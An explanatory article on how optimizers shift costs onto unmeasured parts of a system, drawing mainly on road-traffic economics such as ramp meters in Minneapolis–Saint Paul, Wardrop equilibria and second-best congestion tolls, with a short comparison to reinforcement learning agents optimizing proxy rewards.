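# How optimizers shift costs onto unmeasured parts of a system, in road traffic and in AI

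## What displacement is and how traffic is modeled

Displacement occurs when an optimizer improves one quantity by worsening another that nobody records. An optimizer is any person, agency or program that chooses actions to improve a stated score. The quantities in the score are its measured variables, and all others are unmeasured, however much they matter to the people concerned. The best-documented examples come from road traffic, because engineers have long counted cars and have a mathematical theory of where cars go when a road changes. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem with programs they train to maximize a score.

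Ramp meters are an everyday example. These traffic signals on freeway entrance ramps release waiting cars a few at a time so that they do not swamp the traffic already on the road. According to Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014), the leaders of Minnesota's transportation department saw meters as a way to get slightly more capacity and much better speeds from existing freeways, at far less than the cost of new lanes. The article describes the meters' primary effect as a transfer of delay from the freeway to the ramp. By the late 1990s, some commuters were waiting a long time at some ramps. An agency that looks only at freeway speeds will see a clear gain but miss this wait. *Ramp Meters on Trial* (2002), which compared two freeways in the Minneapolis and Saint Paul area with and without meters, concluded that metering generally helps stretches of freeway but may not shorten whole trips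 once the wait on the ramp is counted.

Most cases mix displacement with real reduction. Suppose ramp meters save drivers 100 hours a day on the freeway but add 60 hours of waiting on the ramps. Sixty hours of delay have moved from the freeway to the ramps, and the other 40 are a real reduction. If the ramp waits came to 120 hours instead, the freeway figures would still show 100 hours saved, but drivers would lose 20 more hours a day overall.

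A cost can go unmeasured without having been displaced. For example, an agency that scores itself on speed leaves out the noise that people living beside a freeway put up with. If the noise is the same with or without ramp meters, the agency is neglecting that cost, not displacing it. Neglect may be a serious fault, but it needs a different remedy. To tell the two apart, one has to know how large the unmeasured cost would have been if the optimizer had not acted, and a single count of the cars waiting on a ramp is not enough to determine that.

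AI researchers also use a broader term, side effect, for any change an agent causes that its task did not require. A scratch that a cleaning robot leaves on a table leg is a side effect, but it does not improve the robot's score. In displacement, the harm makes the better score possible, so stronger optimization can be expected to cause more of it.

### Two channels

Costs reach the unmeasured part of a system in two ways. In the direct channel, the optimizer moves the cost itself. For example, a ramp meter turns red, a car stops, and the delay shifts to the ramp. In the response channel, the optimizer changes something, other people adjust for their own reasons, and their adjustments move the cost elsewhere.

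Ramp meters work through both. Minnesota switched off the meters in the Twin Cities for eight weeks in the fall of 2000, and Zhang and Levinson, in *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, used counts from detectors in the freeway pavement to see how drivers reacted. They concluded that meters lead people to put off short trips unrelated to work until the meters are off. Detectors on the freeway and ramps don't measure the cost to drivers of running errands at a less convenient hour.

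One way to separate the channels is to imagine that nobody else changes their habits. The queue on the ramp would still form, because the signal creates it, but people would run their errands at the same hour as before.

The response channel is harder to trace because even a complete record of the optimizer's actions would not show it. It is also easy to exclude by assumption. Zhang and Levinson point out that earlier research on traffic technology treated the demand for trips as fixed, and an analyst who does this cannot detect a postponed errand. Predicting responses requires a theory of what travelers do when a road becomes faster, slower or more expensive.

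### Links, paths and delay

Traffic engineers call that theory traffic assignment. They represent a road system as a network of links, which are stretches of road between junctions. A path is a chain of links from an origin to a destination. Each pair of origin and destination has a demand, the number of drivers who want to make the trip in, say, an hour. The engineers then work out how the demand divides among the paths. The flow on a link is the total number of vehicles on all the paths that use it.

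Travel time on a link rises with its flow. The most common formula, named after the US Bureau of Public Roads, is

t(x) = t₀ · (1 + α · (x/C)^β)

where x is the flow, t₀ is the travel time on an empty road, C is the capacity, and α and β set how sharply delay sets in. With the customary values of 0.15 and 4, a link that takes 10 minutes when empty takes 11.5 minutes at capacity and 34 minutes at twice capacity. (Demand can exceed capacity in this formula, although the number of cars actually getting through cannot.) The formula is decades old and still standard: *Certified benefit intervals for network changes under user equilibrium* (2026), a recent paper on how to value changes to a road network, lists it among the delay functions that its method covers.

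Drivers choose routes based partly on delay, and their choices change the delay on each route. To judge a proposed road, planners usually guessed the speeds on it and then assigned every vehicle to the quickest route, but the reassigned vehicles would change those speeds. In 1952, Wardrop, a British traffic researcher, proposed two criteria for a consistent answer.

Under the criterion now known as user equilibrium, "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route, so no driver can save time by switching. Wardrop thought this outcome likely in practice, though he granted that road surfaces and comfort also influence drivers. Under the other criterion, the average journey time is as low as possible. This is the simplest form of the system optimum, and a dispatcher who could choose every driver's route would aim for it.

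### Why drivers do not find the best pattern

A small example shows how the two differ. Each hour 1,500 vehicles travel from one town to another. A long road takes 30 minutes however many vehicles use it. A short road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 vehicles on it.

| | User equilibrium | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the short road | 1,000 | 500 |
| Vehicles on the long road | 500 | 1,000 |
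| Minutes on the short road | 30 | 20 |
| Minutes on the long road | 30 | 30 |
| Total vehicle-minutes | 45,000 | 40,000 |

Drivers who choose their own routes fill the short road until it is as slow as the long one. If half of them took the long road instead, 500 people would save 10 minutes each and nobody would lose any time. That split would not last, because each driver on the long road could save 10 minutes by switching.

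The gap comes from external cost, the delay or harm that a traveler imposes on others and does not bear. One more vehicle on the short road adds a fiftieth of a minute to every trip on it. With 750 vehicles on the road, the trip takes 25 minutes, so a driver who switches from the long road saves 5 minutes and delays the others by a total of 15 minutes. In general, the external cost of one more vehicle on a link is x · t′(x), the number of vehicles on the link times the extra time each of them loses. Drivers compare paths by t(x) alone, whereas at the system optimum all used paths between two places have the same value of t(x) + x · t′(x).

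This is displacement on the scale of one car. The driver optimizes their own journey time and does not count the delay they cause everyone else.

A toll equal to the external cost makes drivers pay for the delay they cause, so they compare paths by full cost. At the system optimum in the example, a toll worth 10 minutes raises the short road's cost to 30 minutes, the same as the long road's, so nobody has a reason to switch. Verhoef (2000), in *Second-Best Congestion Pricing in General Networks*, calls such a toll on every link "a rather theoretical construct" because regulators can usually charge on only some roads and must look for a second-best toll.

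How much time drivers waste by choosing their own routes depends on how steeply delay rises with traffic. The encyclopedia article *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) goes through a proof that if delay on every link rises linearly with flow, total travel time at equilibrium is never more than a third above the optimum, whatever the layout of the network. (In the example it is an eighth above.) If delay can rise more steeply, as the square or the cube of the flow, the limit is higher, and no single limit holds for every possible curve. The article shows this with two roads, one of which always takes an hour, while the other takes fⁿ hours when a share f of the traffic uses it. At equilibrium everyone takes the second road and spends an hour on it. If n is large, diverting a small share of the traffic to the first road makes travel on the second almost instantaneous, and total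 travel time falls close to zero.

### What the model can and cannot predict

The example fixes the number of trips, but in reality it varies. Correa and Stier-Moses note that some people take the subway or cancel the trip when roads are too congested. When a road gets faster, some of them come back. Verhoef models this with a demand curve for each pair of origin and destination, where people add trips until the last one is worth just what it costs the person who makes it. Minimizing travel time is then no longer a sensible goal, because a city could do it by stopping all travel. The system optimum becomes the pattern of flows that maximizes the total benefit of trips minus the costs of travel. If the number of trips is fixed, their benefit is fixed too, and this definition reduces to Wardrop's least average time.

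Engineers can compute equilibria for whole cities because of a 1956 result by the economist Martin Beckmann and colleagues. As Correa and Stier-Moses explain, the equilibrium flows are those that minimize a sum in which each link contributes the area under its delay curve from zero up to its flow. If delay on every link strictly increases with flow, only one set of link flows minimizes the sum, but more than one set of path flows can produce those link flows. Verhoef observes that where drivers from two suburbs share a pair of equally fast parallel roads, a driver from one suburb can swap roads with a driver from the other without changing any link flow. So the model can give a definite figure for the traffic that a new toll will send down a side street without determining whose trips those are, and therefore who is shifting costs onto the street.

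A more serious weakness is that the standard model is static, with one flow and one travel time per link for the whole rush hour. When cars arrive faster than a road can pass them, a queue grows backward and delays people on the roads behind it. Verhoef accepts that a static model cannot represent this meaningfully. Such queues are one of the main ways delay moves from monitored roads to unmonitored ones. Planners also use models that follow traffic minute by minute, but researchers agree less about how to build them. Correa and Stier-Moses add that only limited empirical work has tested whether people choose routes as the theory predicts. It seems reasonable to trust the model on which way traffic will shift, and to rely on field measurements for how much.

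### The same problem in AI

In the AI cases, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. After each action, a formula that the designers wrote or trained produces a number called the reward. In reinforcement learning, the designers let the agent act many times and use an algorithm to adjust the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a whole run. If the formula leaves out a variable, the adjustments don't account for it, except where it happens to affect the reward.

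The reward is usually a proxy objective, meaning the score that the optimizer works to improve. The true objective is everything the people concerned care about. Freeway speed is also a proxy, and the true objective behind it would include the wait on the ramp, postponed errands and the air that neighbors breathe. Traffic researchers can write down a good part of the true objective. Verhoef's total of benefits minus costs covers every traveler on every link, though it has no term for people who live beside the road. Nobody has a comparable account of the true objective for an agent that writes software or runs errands on the internet.

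That difference bears on two questions about traffic and AI. The first is whether people can predict from a system's structure, which they can often inspect before anyone acts, that an improvement will turn out to be displacement. The second is how similar the remedies in the two fields are. Some AI researchers have proposed impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward when it changes the world, while traffic engineers set tolls, adjust signals and put counters on neighboring streets. The simplest system for exploring both questions has two roads and a counter on only one of them.

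## Two roads, only one of them measured

*Second-Best Congestion Pricing and User Heterogeneity in Static Transportation Networks* (Kido and Masuda, 2010) models two identical roads between the same two places. On each road, delay costs a driver 10 times the flow, so when a road carries 5 units of traffic, each driver on it loses time worth 50. The units of traffic and money are arbitrary. When the total flow on the two roads is z, the next trip is worth 150 − 10z to the person who makes it.

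Without tolls, each road carries 5 units. A trip costs 50 on either road and the last trip is worth 150 − 100 = 50, so nobody gains by switching roads or staying home. The trips are worth 1,000 in total and delay costs 250 on each road, so welfare, the value of the trips minus the cost of delay, is 500.

Now suppose an agency has a toll booth and a traffic counter on road 1 and neither on road 2. It follows the usual rule of charging drivers on road 1 their external cost. Each extra unit of flow adds 10 to the delay of everyone on the road, so the external cost is 10 times the flow, the same as the driver's own delay. Delay plus toll is therefore 20 times the flow on road 1, while delay alone is 10 times the flow on road 2. Drivers spread out until road 2 carries twice as much traffic as road 1. In the new equilibrium, road 1 has 3 units of flow and a toll of 30, road 2 has 6 units, and a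 trip on either road has a total cost of 60.

| Policy | Toll | Flow on road 1 | Flow on road 2 | Total delay on road 1 | Total delay on road 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 0 | 5 | 5 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Second-best toll on road 1 | 13.6 | 4.09 | 5.45 | 167.4 | 297.5 | 511.4 |
| External-cost toll on road 1 | 30 | 3 | 6 | 90 | 360 | 495 |
| Toll that empties road 1 | 75 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 562.5 | 281.25 |
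| Best tolls on both roads | 37.5 each | 3.75 | 3.75 | 140.6 | 140.6 | 562.5 |

Kido and Masuda give the demand and delay functions, the flows without a toll, the second-best toll and the resulting flows, and the best tolls on both roads. All other figures for these two roads, here and below, were calculated for this reference.

With the toll of 30, total delay on road 1 falls by 160, but 110 of that reappears on road 2. The other 50 is a real reduction, which comes from one unit of trips that people no longer make. Those trips were worth 55 to them, so welfare is 5 lower than without the toll. A counter on road 2 would not have been enough to reveal this loss, because total delay on the two roads still falls, from 500 to 450. The agency would also have to know what the lost trips were worth.

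Raising the toll further keeps reducing delay on road 1, but welfare peaks at a toll of 13.6, returns to its no-toll level at 27.3, and keeps falling after that. An agency could not detect the peak from road 1's delay figures alone. If it simply minimized that delay, it would charge 75 or more and empty the road. Everyone still traveling would crowd onto road 2, and welfare would be 281.25, little more than half its level without a toll.

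### The second-best toll

The usual rule fails here because it treats every driver who leaves road 1 as gone, but some move to road 2. People use road 2 until its delay equals the value of the last trip, so 10y₂ = 150 − 10(y₁ + y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the flows on roads 1 and 2. This gives y₂ = 7.5 − y₁/2, so half of the drivers who leave road 1 move to road 2 and the other half stay home.

Kido and Masuda show that the best toll on road 1 is the external cost there minus half the external cost on road 2. At the flows this toll produces, it equals 450/11 − ½ · 600/11 = 150/11, or about 13.6. The toll of 30 is too high because it ignores the cost added on road 2. At the original flows, a driver who leaves road 1 saves the others there 50 and adds an average of 25 to the costs of drivers on road 2, for a net saving of 25. Once the flows are 3 and 6, the saving on road 1 is 30 and the expected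 added cost on road 2 is half of 60, also 30, so the last drivers to leave produce no net reduction in delay to others, even though the toll is still 30.

Verhoef (2006), in *Second-Best Road Pricing through Highway Franchising*, gives the general formula for two parallel roads:

τ = N_T · c_T′ − s · N_U · c_U′, with s = −D′ / (c_U′ − D′)

T is the road with the toll and U is the one without. N is the flow on a road, c′ is how steeply its cost rises with flow, and D′ is the slope of the demand curve, which is negative. The variable s is the share of the traffic leaving T that moves to U.

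If the number of trips is fixed, everyone who leaves the tolled road moves to the other, so s is 1. The best toll is then the difference between the two roads' external costs, which is zero for identical roads. Verhoef and Small (1999) note in *Product Differentiation on Roads* that the second-best toll is usually well below the toll an agency would set if it could charge everywhere, and may be negative. It is negative when diverted drivers would do more harm on the free road than on the tolled one.

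If the free road never congests, c_U′ is zero and the toll equals the external cost on the tolled road. This is why tolling only the short road was enough in the first section's example, where the long road never slowed down.

The earliest version of the model also had an uncongested alternative. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, traces it to Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described carts choosing between two roads and argued that a well-chosen tax on one of them would leave people better off. Pigou used the example to support his broader claim that industries with rising costs produce too much. Frank Knight rejected that claim in 1924 and pointed out that a private owner of the congested road would charge the efficient price without any tax. Pigou dropped the example from later editions, and transportation economists returned to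 it in the 1950s.

The case with congestion on both roads took longer to solve. Marchand (1968), *A Note on Optimal Tolls in an Imperfect Environment*, credits the solution to Levy-Lambert, a French mining engineer and economist, and derives it again from a model of the whole economy. Levy-Lambert (1965), *Le péage sur les autoroutes et la théorie économique*, gives an early derivation and a worked example of a motorway beside a three-lane road. The best toll would be 5 centimes per kilometer if the motorway stood alone, but it is 3 centimes beside the free road. If the government could charge on both, the best tolls would be 3.8 centimes on the motorway and 2 on the road. Keeping the motorway toll at 5 centimes would raise traffic on the free road from 10,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day.

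In that example, a toll on one road avoids most of the loss. Levy-Lambert puts the yearly loss at about 115,000 francs per kilometer with no tolls, and about 15,000 with the best toll on the motorway alone. With Kido and Masuda's roads, the second-best toll achieves only 11.4 of a possible gain of 62.5, or 18%. The results differ partly because Levy-Lambert's motorway carries more than four-fifths of the traffic, and partly because only a third of the drivers who leave it move to the other road, where delay rises steeply, since the assumed demand is very sensitive to cost. Levy-Lambert thought that demand was probably less sensitive in reality, so more drivers would divert.

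In *Congestion Pricing with an Untolled Alternative*, Bernstein and El Sanhouri (1994) prove that, for two routes with linear costs, a toll on only one route cannot achieve both the best division of traffic and the best number of drivers. With Kido and Masuda's roads, the best division is an even split, which requires a toll of zero. The best number of trips is 7.5 units, but to reach it with a toll on road 1 alone, the agency has to charge 75, which puts all 7.5 units on road 2.

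Collecting tolls is expensive, so charging on both roads may not always be best. Verhoef, Nijkamp and Rietveld (1996), in *Second-best congestion pricing*, examine whether those costs can make charging on one road better overall than charging on both.

### The same two roads end to end

If the same two roads are instead in series, every trip uses road 1 and then road 2. Demand is unchanged. Each driver is now delayed on both roads, by 20z in total, and people travel until 150 − 10z = 20z, which gives a flow of 5. Road 1 carries 5 units and delays each driver by 50, as it did when the roads were side by side. Welfare is 125, lower than before because there are half as many trips and each one involves twice the delay.

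The agency again charges the external cost on road 1. This time the toll settles at 37.5 and the flow at 3.75.

| | Side by side | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Flow on road 1 before the toll | 5 | 5 |
| Delay per driver on road 1 before the toll | 50 | 50 |
| Total delay on road 1, before and after | 250, 90 | 250, 140.6 |
| Total delay on road 2, before and after | 250, 360 | 250, 140.6 |
| Welfare, before and after | 500, 495 | 125, 210.9 |

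The roads are now complements instead of substitutes, because drivers use both on the same trip. Everyone who stops using road 1 also stops using road 2, so the unmeasured road improves too. The toll achieves 86% of the possible gain, but it is too low. Verhoef's 2006 paper shows that when a free road lies in series with a tolled one, the best toll covers the external cost on both. Here that toll is 60, which reduces the flow to 3 and raises welfare to 225.

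If the agency looked only at road 1, it would rank the two tolls in the wrong order. Delay on that road falls by 64% when the roads are side by side and by 44% when they are end to end, but only the toll in the end-to-end case makes people better off.

Before the toll, nobody could tell the two networks apart using data from road 1. Adding a counter on road 2 would not help, because that road also carries 5 units in both cases. A map would show the difference, as would a count of trips, since people make 10 units of trips in one network and 5 in the other. Once the toll starts, a counter on road 2 would also show the difference, because the flow there rises to 6 units in the first network and falls to 3.75 in the second.

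A trial toll without that second counter is harder to interpret. A toll of 15 would cut road 1's flow to 4 if the roads were side by side and to 4.5 if they were end to end. But a large drop can also mean that people give up trips easily, so the agency would have to know the demand curve to tell the two layouts apart.

Road 1's delay is still not a safe target when the roads are in series. An agency that minimized it would charge 150, so nobody would travel and welfare would be zero. No delay would move to road 2. The loss would come entirely from trips not taken, whose value a traffic counter does not measure.

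The same contrast appears when the optimizer is a private owner maximizing toll revenue. With the roads side by side, the owner of road 1 charges 37.5 and welfare falls from 500 to 476.6. With the roads end to end, the owner charges 75, well above the best toll, but welfare still rises from 125 to 218.75. According to Verhoef and Small, earlier studies of parallel roads also found that private tolls usually left people worse off than no tolls. Knight's efficient owner is the exception. Under the formulas in Verhoef's 2006 paper, the toll that earns the most is also the best one if the free road never congests.

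### A larger network

Real networks combine both arrangements. Verhoef's 2000 paper simulates a simplified morning rush hour around a city like Amsterdam, with three places of origin, one smaller city and one large one. Two four-lane highways lead toward the large city and share a final stretch of road. Seven of the model's ten links are roads. The other three add no traffic delay and are included only so that the government can charge for parking or for a license to drive.

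For each policy, Verhoef computed the best tolls and the resulting welfare gain, as a share of the gain from the best tolls on every link.

| Policy | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|
| Pay-lanes: a toll on one lane of each highway | 0.9% |
| Free-lanes: a toll on three of the four lanes | 7.2% |
| A charge for public parking in the large city | 38.7% |
| A toll ring around the large city | 78.0% |
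| A toll on all lanes of both highways | 80.6% |
| Area licenses: one flat fee for any trip | 88.2% |

The first two policies do badly because drivers can avoid the toll by changing lanes. On the busier highway, pay-lanes reduce traffic in the tolled lane by about 7% and raise it in the other three by about 2%. Since those three lanes together carry three times as much traffic, roughly nine in ten of the drivers who leave the tolled lane move into them. Before the toll, an extra car causes the same external cost in any lane, so moving it to another lane achieves almost nothing. The best toll is therefore only about 0.21 Dutch guilders, compared with 4.48 when all four lanes have a toll.

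Tolling all but one lane does somewhat better than tolling only one, because the single free lane soon fills up and more people give up the trip. But most of the benefit comes from tolling every lane, which leaves drivers no free alternative. On the busier highway, tolling only one lane achieves about 1% of the attainable gain and tolling only the other three achieves about 6%, while tolling all four achieves 61%.

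The toll ring is more like the case of two roads joined end to end. It charges everyone who enters the large city, much as New York's toll does for part of Manhattan. The best toll on the final stretch of road is 3.89 guilders if it is the only toll, but 1.86 if every other link has one too. The higher toll makes up for congestion on the untolled roads that drivers use to get there. Drivers bound for the smaller city never reach the ring and pay nothing, which is one reason the ring performs worse than area licenses.

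Area licenses perform best even though everyone pays the same 3.46 guilders, while ideal tolls would range from 1.83 to 6.10 depending on the trip. In this network, charging every driver roughly the right amount is better than charging exactly the right amount on some roads and leaving others free. Kido and Masuda found something similar in a two-road network with two types of drivers, one of which values time more. With a toll on one road, charging the two types different amounts raised welfare by at most 3.4% in the cases they tried. In the case they report in full, optimal control of both roads raised welfare 40% above that level.

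The percentages assume that delay and demand are linear, that queues don't spread from one road to another, and that all drivers value their time equally. The last assumption matters most for pay-lanes, since a fast lane is worth more to people in a hurry. Verhoef and Small found that ignoring such differences understated the gain from a toll on one of two parallel roads by a factor of nine. Nine times 0.9% would still be only about 8%. When Verhoef doubled the sensitivity of demand, pay-lanes rose to 1.7% and free-lanes to 12.7%, while the other results barely changed.

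Verhoef warns that the figures hold only for this network and these parameters. The lanes in the model are also perfect substitutes, but Rouwendal and Verhoef point out in *Second-best Pricing for Imperfect Substitutes in Urban Networks* that most parallel roads probably are not. If drivers have other reasons to prefer the tolled road, fewer will leave it for the free one. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the exact percentages, at least where drivers can easily switch to a free road.

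### How much an agency has to know

If all drivers value time and money alike, an agency with a toll booth on every road can produce the system optimum with external-cost tolls, setting each one from that road's own traffic and delay curve without studying the network. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, show that this guarantee fails when some drivers hardly respond to tolls and the agency doesn't know how many.

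In their example, two units of traffic cross a network with a total delay of 4, which is already the lowest possible. The agency then charges the external cost on every road, but half the drivers ignore tolls and take a zigzag path over both roads that congest. The other half avoid the tolls by taking a slow road that never congests, and total delay rises to 5.

Brown and Marden prove that other rules have the same problem. They judge a rule by its worst case, which is how far total delay can exceed the optimum across all networks and mixes of drivers. If a rule uses only each road's own data and improves that worst case, there is some other network where it makes total delay higher than it would be with no tolls. Safe rules do exist for networks made up only of separate parallel paths, where every path has a toll, but the agency can rely on one only if it knows that its network has that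 shape.

Data on the whole network are much more useful, even if they all date from before the toll. *Second-best congestion pricing in general static transportation networks with elastic demands* (Verhoef, 2002) extends the second-best toll to networks of any shape and any set of tolled links. The 2000 simulation uses that theory to predict where a single toll would bring the largest benefit. For each link, Verhoef estimated the best toll and the benefit of the first small increase from zero, then multiplied the two and halved the result to predict the gain. The calculation uses the demand for each trip, the delay curve of every link and the flows without tolls.

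The predictions ranked all ten links correctly, from the area license at 88% of the attainable gain down to a single highway lane at 0.2%. Straight-line demand and delay curves probably made the task easier than it would be in a real city. The largest errors were on the links with a free lane alongside, where the predicted gain was nearly twice the actual gain. Re-estimating the toll after traffic had responded to the first estimate removed most of the error.

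## Ramp meters in Minneapolis and Saint Paul

In the toll example, a charge on one of two roads joined end to end reduced congestion on both, because some people gave up the whole trip. An entrance ramp and its freeway are also joined end to end, but with a ramp meter, most of the same drivers still make the trip and wait on the ramp instead of the freeway.

In his Streets.mn article on the meters, transportation researcher David Levinson gives two purposes for them. They space out merging cars, which smooths traffic and reduces crashes, and they keep the number of cars heading for a bottleneck just below its capacity. The second purpose determines how much of the delay the meters eliminate and how much they only move.

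Suppose cars reach a bottleneck at a rate of 6,600 an hour for one hour and 4,800 an hour after that. If 6,000 an hour can get through, a queue of 600 cars builds up and takes another half hour to clear. Drivers lose a total of 450 hours, whether they wait on the freeway or on the ramps. But suppose a queue on the freeway causes stop-and-go merging, which cuts the flow to 5,700 cars an hour. The queue then reaches 900 cars and takes an hour to clear, and drivers lose 900 hours. Meters that prevent this breakdown save 450 hours and move the other 450 to the ramps. The freeway detectors record a saving of all 900 hours because they don't measure delay on the ramps.

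### What the engineers watched

Minnesota's transportation department first tested meters in 1969. By 2000 it had about 430 of them on 210 miles of freeway, according to Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation*, the official study of what happened when the state switched them off.

According to Levinson, waits at some ramps had passed 20 minutes by the late 1990s, but the engineers in charge looked at freeway flow and speed and did not see ramp delay as an important metric. They reasoned that if meters let the freeway carry more cars at higher speeds, fewer people were using slower roads, so total delay must be lower. This argument leaves out the time drivers spent waiting at the ramps. Levinson adds that the engineers were indifferent to some drivers having long commutes so that others could have shorter ones. In 1999 the chief ramp meter engineer told a Minneapolis newspaper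 that drivers with no faster route were people "I would encourage to change jobs or change houses."

Levinson was not a neutral observer. The state later kept university researchers out of the official study because the department had funded them, and Levinson's account is mostly a paraphrase of what the engineers said. Still, the account is consistent with the fact that freeway traffic was easier to measure than waits at the ramps. Detectors in the freeway pavement logged traffic every 30 seconds, but Cambridge Systematics had to post at least two observers at each ramp it examined to time the waits for the official study.

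### The shutdown

In 1999 Dick Day, a state senator from a town outside the metered area, began a campaign to turn off every meter. The department commissioned three university studies, none of which involved a shutdown. In 2000 the legislature required a study that included a shutdown, with results due before its next session. Consultants led by Cambridge Systematics carried out the study for $651,600.

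The team collected data with the meters running from September 11 to October 15, 2000. The department announced the shutdown a week ahead, which gave drivers time to plan but little time to change their habits before it began. On October 16 it set all the meters to flashing yellow. Data collection ended on November 17, before the holiday shopping season, and the meters stayed off until December 8.

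Measuring the whole system would have cost too much, so the team chose four freeways to represent the rest:

- I-494, part of the beltway, which carries commuters between suburbs
- I-35W south of the city, where a river crossing leaves few other routes
- I-94, which connects the two downtowns
- I-35E, which leads into Saint Paul from the northern suburbs

Team members drove these freeways and nearby parallel streets, passing as many cars as passed them, to record typical speeds. Cambridge Systematics found that without meters, the average freeway trip over a stretch of about nine miles took 13.2 minutes instead of 10.8, an increase of 22%, or about 2.5 minutes per vehicle. But drivers no longer had to wait about 2.3 minutes at the ramp.

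Crashes on metered freeways during peak periods rose 82%, from 261 to 476. Much of that rise was seasonal, because the second period had shorter days and worse weather. In 1998 and 1999, with meters running throughout, crashes rose from an average of 236 to 341 between the same parts of the year. The same percentage rise would have produced 377 crashes in 2000, and the actual number was 26% higher. That 26% is uncertain because the counts are small. If crashes occur independently, its 95% range is roughly 4% to 53%.

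The team did not correct travel times in the same way. It pooled the data after finding that weather, darkness and incidents mostly made no difference. But speeds did differ between wet and dry days, so autumn weather may have caused some of the slowdown.

### Adding up the hours

In an average corridor and peak period, meters saved 14,442 vehicles 2.45 minutes each on the freeway, or about 590 hours in total. They also delayed 13,424 vehicles by 2.31 minutes each on the ramps, or about 516 hours. The ramp delays therefore offset about 88% of the freeway saving, leaving a net saving of about 73 hours.

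Cambridge Systematics applied each corridor's results to similar freeways to estimate the effect on the whole region, and the margin between time saved on freeways and time spent waiting at ramps became much thinner. Metering saved a net 25,121 person-hours a year, or about 100 hours per operating day across the metropolitan area. Cambridge Systematics also estimated that people spent a combined 70.5 hours a day waiting at the average meter. If all 430 meters ran on all 247 operating days, that comes to about 7.5 million hours a year. The time saved on freeways exceeded this by about a third of 1%, so a 1% error in either total could turn the net gain into a loss.

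It seems safest to conclude that metering left total travel time about where it was, which is consistent with *Ramp Meters on Trial*.

Yet Cambridge Systematics put the total benefit of metering at $40 million a year, and hardly any of that came from average travel time.

| Effect of metering | Amount per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 25,121 hours saved | $0.2 million |
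| Reliability | 2.58 million hours of unexpected delay avoided | $25.4 million |
| Crashes | 1,041 avoided | $18.2 million |
| Emissions | 1,161 tons avoided | $4.1 million |
| Fuel | 5.5 million gallons more used | −$8.0 million |
| Total | | $40.0 million |

The meters cost about $2.6 million a year, so the benefits were about 15 times the cost. The benefits were 5 times the $7.9 million cost of the whole congestion management system, which included cameras and detectors that would have been useful anyway.

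The team measured reliability, or how predictable a trip is, by the standard deviation of travel time, which shows how far trips typically stray from the average. It valued a minute of standard deviation the same as a minute of ordinary travel. The team called this cautious because other research suggested that unexpected delay might be worth three times as much.

The reliability gain in the regional accounts is harder to accept, because it is about 100 times the gain in average travel time. In the corridors, metering reduced the standard deviation of travel time by 1.90 minutes on the freeway and raised it by about 1.85 minutes on the ramps. With the same traffic as above, that is a net gain of about 43 hours per peak period, less than the 73 hours for average travel time. *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, which analyzed several freeways in the afternoon peak, put the benefit from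 reliability at about 37% of the benefit from shorter average times.

The crash figure is also weakly supported. About three-quarters of its value comes from avoided injuries and deaths, including $6.6 million for 5.6 fatal crashes a year. But neither study period had any fatal crashes, and injury crashes rose only about 3% more than the season would explain, in a sample too small for firm conclusions. The clear increase was in crashes that only damaged property, which rose 33%.

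However, the team may have overstated the fuel loss, because it based the estimate on average speeds and ignored the extra fuel that cars burn in stop-and-go traffic. Studies in four other areas found that metering saved fuel.

Without the reliability gain, the total would be about $14.6 million, well above the cost of the meters. Without the benefit from fewer injury and fatal crashes as well, it would be about $1.1 million, which is less than the meters cost unless the fuel loss estimate is wrong. So the case for metering doesn't depend on travel time, but it needs either a substantial gain in reliability or a reduction in serious crashes. Both are plausible, but the study's evidence for their size is weak.

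### Who gained and who lost

A driver waits at the meter once but saves time on every mile of freeway, so drivers on short trips are the most likely to lose time overall. Based on the study's averages, a driver had to travel about 8.5 miles on the freeway to make up for the wait.

The results differ greatly between corridors, which the averages don't show. The table gives the effect of metering on a driver who waited at one meter and then drove the whole stretch the team measured.

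| Freeway and peak period | Minutes saved on the freeway | Minutes added on the ramp | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-494 north, afternoon | 1.3 | 3.7 | −2.4 |
| I-494 south, morning | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| I-35W north, morning | 0.8 | 3.1 | −2.3 |
| I-94 east, afternoon | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| I-94 west, morning | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| I-94 west, afternoon | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| I-35E north, afternoon | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
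| I-35E south, morning | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

In three of the eight cases, even this driver lost time. Drivers seem to have noticed the changes in their travel times, since in telephone surveys during the shutdown, travelers on I-35W tended to think their trips had become shorter, while those on I-494 thought theirs had become longer.

*Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters* (Levinson and Zhang, 2004) found the same pattern on Highway 169, a freeway outside the official study's four corridors. In the afternoon peak, metering hurt drivers who traveled three exits or fewer and helped those who went farther.

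The meters most clearly benefited drivers who never waited at them. Only 54% of peak travelers in the study corridors routinely met a working meter. The rest used carpool bypass lanes, passed meters that were flashing yellow, or had entered the freeway beyond the metered area. People who started farthest from the urban core were the most likely to say that traffic got worse during the shutdown. Any of Senator Day's constituents who commuted to the Twin Cities were probably in this group, so the meters he opposed were likely saving them time.

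Other cities have treated this as a question of fairness. Cambridge Systematics notes that in Detroit, ramps near the city center had meters only for traffic in the less busy direction.

### Traffic the study did not count

With the meters off, freeways carried about 9% fewer vehicles in the peak, or some 1,275 per corridor. The team looked for the missing vehicles on parallel streets and found almost no change on average, though some individual changes were large. On Marshall Avenue, which runs parallel to I-94, traffic rose 40% eastbound in the afternoon and fell 40% westbound in the morning.

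Some drivers left earlier, and bus ridership hardly changed. Cambridge Systematics thought the other missing cars had most likely moved to different hours or to local streets it was not observing, and that some people might have given up their trips. Its accounts cover only freeways and ramps, so they leave out any delay these drivers added to local streets when the meters were off.

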